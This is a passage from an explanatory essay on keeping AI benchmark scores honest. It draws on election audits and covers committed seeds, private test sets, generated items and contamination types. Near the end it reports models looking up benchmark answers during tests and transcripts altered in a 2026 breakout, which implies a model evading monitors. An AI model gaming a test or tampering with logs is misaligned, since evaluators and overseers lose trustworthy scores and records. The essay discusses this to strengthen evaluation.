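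On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting until they have at least 20 digits. These digits are the seed for a published program that picks the ballots. The audit continues until it meets its risk limit or officials have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, and for this type of audit it is at most 5% in statewide contests.

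Publishing the seed at this point does no harm, because the counties can no longer change their results, and it lets outsiders check the draw. *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, from the election office in Orange County, California, gives the county's 20-digit seed and names the program so that observers can reproduce the sample. There are $10^{20}$ possible 20-digit seeds, far too many for anyone to prepare for each one.

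A hash works as a commitment only if it is published before the draw. After a June 2026 runoff, Georgia hand-counted 401 batches of ballots and published its machine tallies. According to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026), readers can compare the hash of the tally file with one that an official posted on 25 June. A match proves that nobody has changed the tallies since then. If officials had drawn the batches before posting the hash, a match would not rule out a change made between the two.

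Calandrino and colleagues also doubt that watching a dice roll is enough, since a skilled cheat can swap or weight dice in plain sight. In their alternative, each participant rolls 50 digits in private and puts them in a sealed envelope. Officials open the envelopes together, and a computer combines all the numbers into one seed. If even one participant rolled honestly and kept the numbers secret, nobody could have predicted the seed.

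### Committing to a model and a pool

A benchmark could use the same procedure. The developer publishes a hash of the model and its settings, and the evaluator publishes a hash of the pool, the answer key and the marking rules. Then both, and perhaps a rival developer, contribute sealed numbers to the seed. The evaluator's hash protects developers too, because the evaluator can't later swap in items that suit a favoured model. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, outsiders have to trust that it is the version the developer committed to.

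A fair draw from a benchmark's pool does not protect against earlier training on the whole pool, because the pool usually represents a wider population of items. An election audit avoids this problem because it samples from all the ballots, which are its whole target population.

The commitment needs to include settings because they can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on a private set of interactive puzzle games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with software that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI had already found that these two features tripled scores on the public games, as described in its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

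Trying several settings on the private games and reporting only the best score would bias that score, but choosing settings on the public games doesn't. ARC Prize avoids most of this bias by publishing results for both conditions and every level of reasoning effort. In the second condition, the six levels scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so choosing the highest made little difference.

If several developers want to compare models, they should all commit before one shared draw, so that every model is tested on the same items and the comparison keeps the precision of paired scores.

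### Sequestered data

In a sequestered test, a third party holds the data and developers submit their models to that party for testing. NIST (2026) launched such a programme in July, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), with three tests and results from one model. Data providers contribute datasets that others can't access. NIST plans to publish each score with a measure of uncertainty.

Sequestration keeps the items from model developers but not from the organizations that supplied them. If a data provider also submitted a model, NIST would need some other assurance that the provider hadn't trained on its own data. Sequestration also doesn't limit what a developer can learn from repeated scores.

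NIST's *AITE Overview* lists tests with 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on checking variants in human genomes and 3,000 on recognizing public safety events in images. None of these tests uses a plain pass rate. The quantum-dot test uses mean squared error. If its trials are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation of the squared errors divided by $\sqrt{641}$.

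The image test is scored with a cost function, which typically combines missed events with false alarms. The score's precision can depend heavily on how many images show an event. If 300 of the 3,000 images did and a model missed 10% of those 300, the miss rate would have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Using all 3,000 images in the formula would understate the standard error as 0.5 points.

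These errors describe performance on further cases from the same sources. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, though it hopes that some generalization will become possible as the number of datasets grows.

### Semi-private and private sets

Companies rarely hand over their leading models, so evaluators usually send the test items to the company's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every such request contains the full question, which the company could log and later use in training. Even if the items were new to the model tested, the company's later models may have trained on them.

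ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, calls the tasks it uses this way "semi-private". It requires companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It also tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool. Rounding scores or reporting only clear improvements, as the Ladder does, would further limit what companies could learn from repeated testing.

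ARC Prize compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks to look for overfitting. It treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also has to narrow as both scores approach 100%, so this sign is least reliable for the highest-scoring models.

For independent submissions on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 points. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private tasks. At a pass rate of 50%, a score on 120 tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points, so an honest submission would miss the 3-point limit about half the time even if the public score had no error. Honest submissions with very low or very high pass rates would miss it less often, because their scores vary less.

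Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which is used to decide the annual competition. In 2025, ARC Prize required entrants to share their solutions before seeing their final scores, and ran them without internet access. These restrictions block nearly every way entrants could learn the items, but they also exclude any system that depends on a commercial model's servers.

For both sets, the standard error describes performance on further puzzles of the same design. The 2025 grand prize required 85%, or 102 of the 120 private tasks. A system that solves 80% of such puzzles would reach that score by luck about one time in ten.

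### New items and generated items

Evaluators can also use items written after the model was finished. The developer can't have known these items while building the model, even if nobody kept them secret before the test. The items must be written after the developer last changed the model or its settings, which may be months after the training cut-off. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, although the recent problems may also have been harder.

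The standard error for a test of new items applies to other items from the same source and period. It does not cover next year's contest if the setters change. The developer can also still practise on years of similar problems.

Generating items with a program is the closest match to an election audit. The evaluator can publish the program, wait for developers to commit to their models, and then roll dice for the seed. Anyone can then regenerate the test and check it, so no items need to be kept secret. Developers can know the program without breaking the independence condition, because nobody knows the seed when the models are fixed.

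The standard error then applies to the program's output, not to the subject the program is supposed to cover. It also has to account for clustering among items that share a template. A bug in one template can make every answer generated from it wrong.

Angulo and colleagues say that publishing the generation procedure helps against training on familiar patterns. That seems too optimistic, because a developer who has the program can generate unlimited practice material. Regenerating the items exposes a model that has memorized particular names and numbers, but not one that has practised every template.

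Evaluators could also make the kinds of item unpredictable. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which a tester announces two possible sets of weights for different skills and picks one at random. Test takers who would have concentrated on the most rewarding skill then spread their effort across skills. In that model, the random scheme can beat any fully announced one if test takers dislike risk and know more than the tester about their own strengths. An evaluator could similarly commit to a list of templates and draw only some of them, although developers with large budgets might practise them all.

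### Encrypted evaluation

Evaluators want to hide their test items from developers, who in turn want to keep their models private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines a privacy problem as an overlap between the information one side needs and the information the other wants to keep private.

Cryptographic methods can calculate a result from two secret inputs without revealing either. In principle, they could score a model without showing the items to the developer or the model to the evaluator. They require much more computation than an ordinary test, which is a serious obstacle for large language models. Running the model on isolated hardware that both sides trust requires less computation, but then the secrecy depends on that hardware.

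Encrypting a published test file is simpler but protects against less. It keeps readable items out of data collected from the web. However, anyone with the key can read them, and the evaluator still has to send them to the model as unencrypted text.

These methods change who can see the items, but not the population the items came from. If an encrypted test is drawn from a narrow pool, its standard error still reflects only sampling error within that pool.

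### What private items leave open

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, according to which precautions fail to stop it. Holding out a private test set stops only the direct type. To see what developers and evaluators disclose, they had two outside coders read system cards (the reports that developers publish with their models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. The table gives the share of 38 documents that fully reported a precaution for each type. The last row covers only the 21 documents where the model could access outside information during the test.

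| Type | What reaches the model | Main precaution | Fully reported | Coder agreement ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording | Keep items private | 5% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | The document the item came from | Track sources, or require several to be combined | 0% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | Ask about outcomes unknown at the cut-off | 8% | 0.31 |
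| Distributional | The pattern that items share | Change or regenerate items | 8% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolate the model and read its transcripts | 5% | 0.24 |

Derivative contamination can affect a private test of clinical genetics if its writers worked from published case reports, because the model may have memorized the reports even if the questions were never in its training data. In a temporal case, the model must predict from older evidence which gene causes a disease, but its training data include the later discovery.

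Neither case violates the independence condition if the model has the same advantage throughout the pool. The standard error is still correct for questions about published cases or past discoveries, but it can't be used to judge how the model would do with a new patient or an unsolved problem. The same is true of distributional contamination, so an unpredictable draw can't solve it.

The coders' agreement was low, with a median $\kappa$ of 0.21 across the study's eight variables. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. One coder later recoded five documents and agreed with their own earlier work at 0.84, though five documents are too few to make that a firm benchmark.

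Some of the low values are less bad than they look. In the main part of the study, the coders gave the same code for derivative and distributional contamination to 79% of the documents they both assessed. Nearly every code was "absent", so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. For acquired contamination, they agreed on only 55% of the documents, and many disputes were over whether the category applied.

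One of the study's authors settled the disputes, and half of the 38 documents came from seven organizations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The finding that disclosure is rare is more certain. Even when partial mentions count, only 21% of the documents addressed direct contamination, and none fully addressed all five types. Angulo and colleagues propose a form on which evaluators would mark each type as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. The "unknown" option is useful because most evaluators can't inspect a company's training data.

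### Answers found during the test

Even when the developer cannot predict which items will be drawn, the score can mislead if the model can look up the answers. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the maintainers of SWE-bench that the software repositories given to models could contain the later fixes, which a model could find without going online. They also cite a 2026 study in which restricting access to those fixes lowered scores. Other work from 2025 found that models with web search retrieved benchmark questions together with their answers.

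The effect of look-up on the standard error depends on which answers the model can find. If the answers to the whole pool are online, the model gains on drawn and undrawn items alike, and the score fairly estimates how well a model with web access answers questions with published answers. If only the answers to the drawn items are available, because an earlier test exposed them, the gain biases the score as a leak would.

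Whether a model finds the answers during a test depends on what it can reach in that run, so a benchmark's makers can't certify in advance that it won't. The evaluator has to remove answers from the test environment, restrict network access and review the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues don't count telling the model not to look for answers as a precaution, since that relies on the model to comply.

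Reviewing only some of the transcripts can miss look-ups that inflate the score. Suppose a model looks up 25 of 500 answers and would have solved half of those items anyway. Its score rises by 2.5 points, slightly more than the standard error at a pass rate of 50%. An evaluator who reads 50 transcripts chosen at random has about a 7% chance of seeing none of the look-ups. Automated searches of all the transcripts can reduce that risk, but investigators found altered transcripts in the July 2026 breakout, so evaluators also need monitoring that the model can't access.

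### The costs of secrecy

Keeping test items secret makes it harder for developers to tailor models to them, but it also stops outsiders from checking the scores. Truong and colleagues worry about companies that rank models on their own private benchmarks and also sell services to the models' developers, because such a company could shape its test to suit paying clients. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened. Their example of a private benchmark with little public documentation is SEAL, a set of leaderboards run by Scale AI.

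They recommend keeping the items private while publishing what the test measures, how it is scored and the evidence that the scores measure what they are meant to. The SAT, an American college admissions test, works roughly this way. Its questions stay confidential, but the College Board publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' college grades. However, publishing the design makes it easier for developers to prepare for the kinds of item they expect.

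Wrong answer keys can also go unnoticed for longer when few people see the items. Most of FrontierMath's problems were private, and many turned out to be faulty. Careful testing beforehand can prevent some of these errors. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, at least two people independently solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, which makes an impossible task or a wrong key less likely. That check is harder to do when each item takes an expert several days.

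Evaluators can let outsiders check a private test after retiring it. If they published a hash of the items and answer key before the draw, they can release the files and anyone can confirm that they match the hash. If they also release the model's answers, outsiders can recalculate the score and look for errors in the answer key. Any corrections will come after the original score has been published, but the process makes it harder for companies and evaluators to hide mistakes.

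Retiring items leaves fewer for each test, however, which increases sampling error. An evaluator with 1,200 private items could use them all in one test, with a standard error of 1.4 points at a pass rate of 50%. Dividing them into three yearly tests of 400 would raise the standard error of each to 2.5 points. The difference between the scores of two models tested in different years would have a standard error of 3.5 points, so an improvement of less than about 7 points could be due to which items were drawn.
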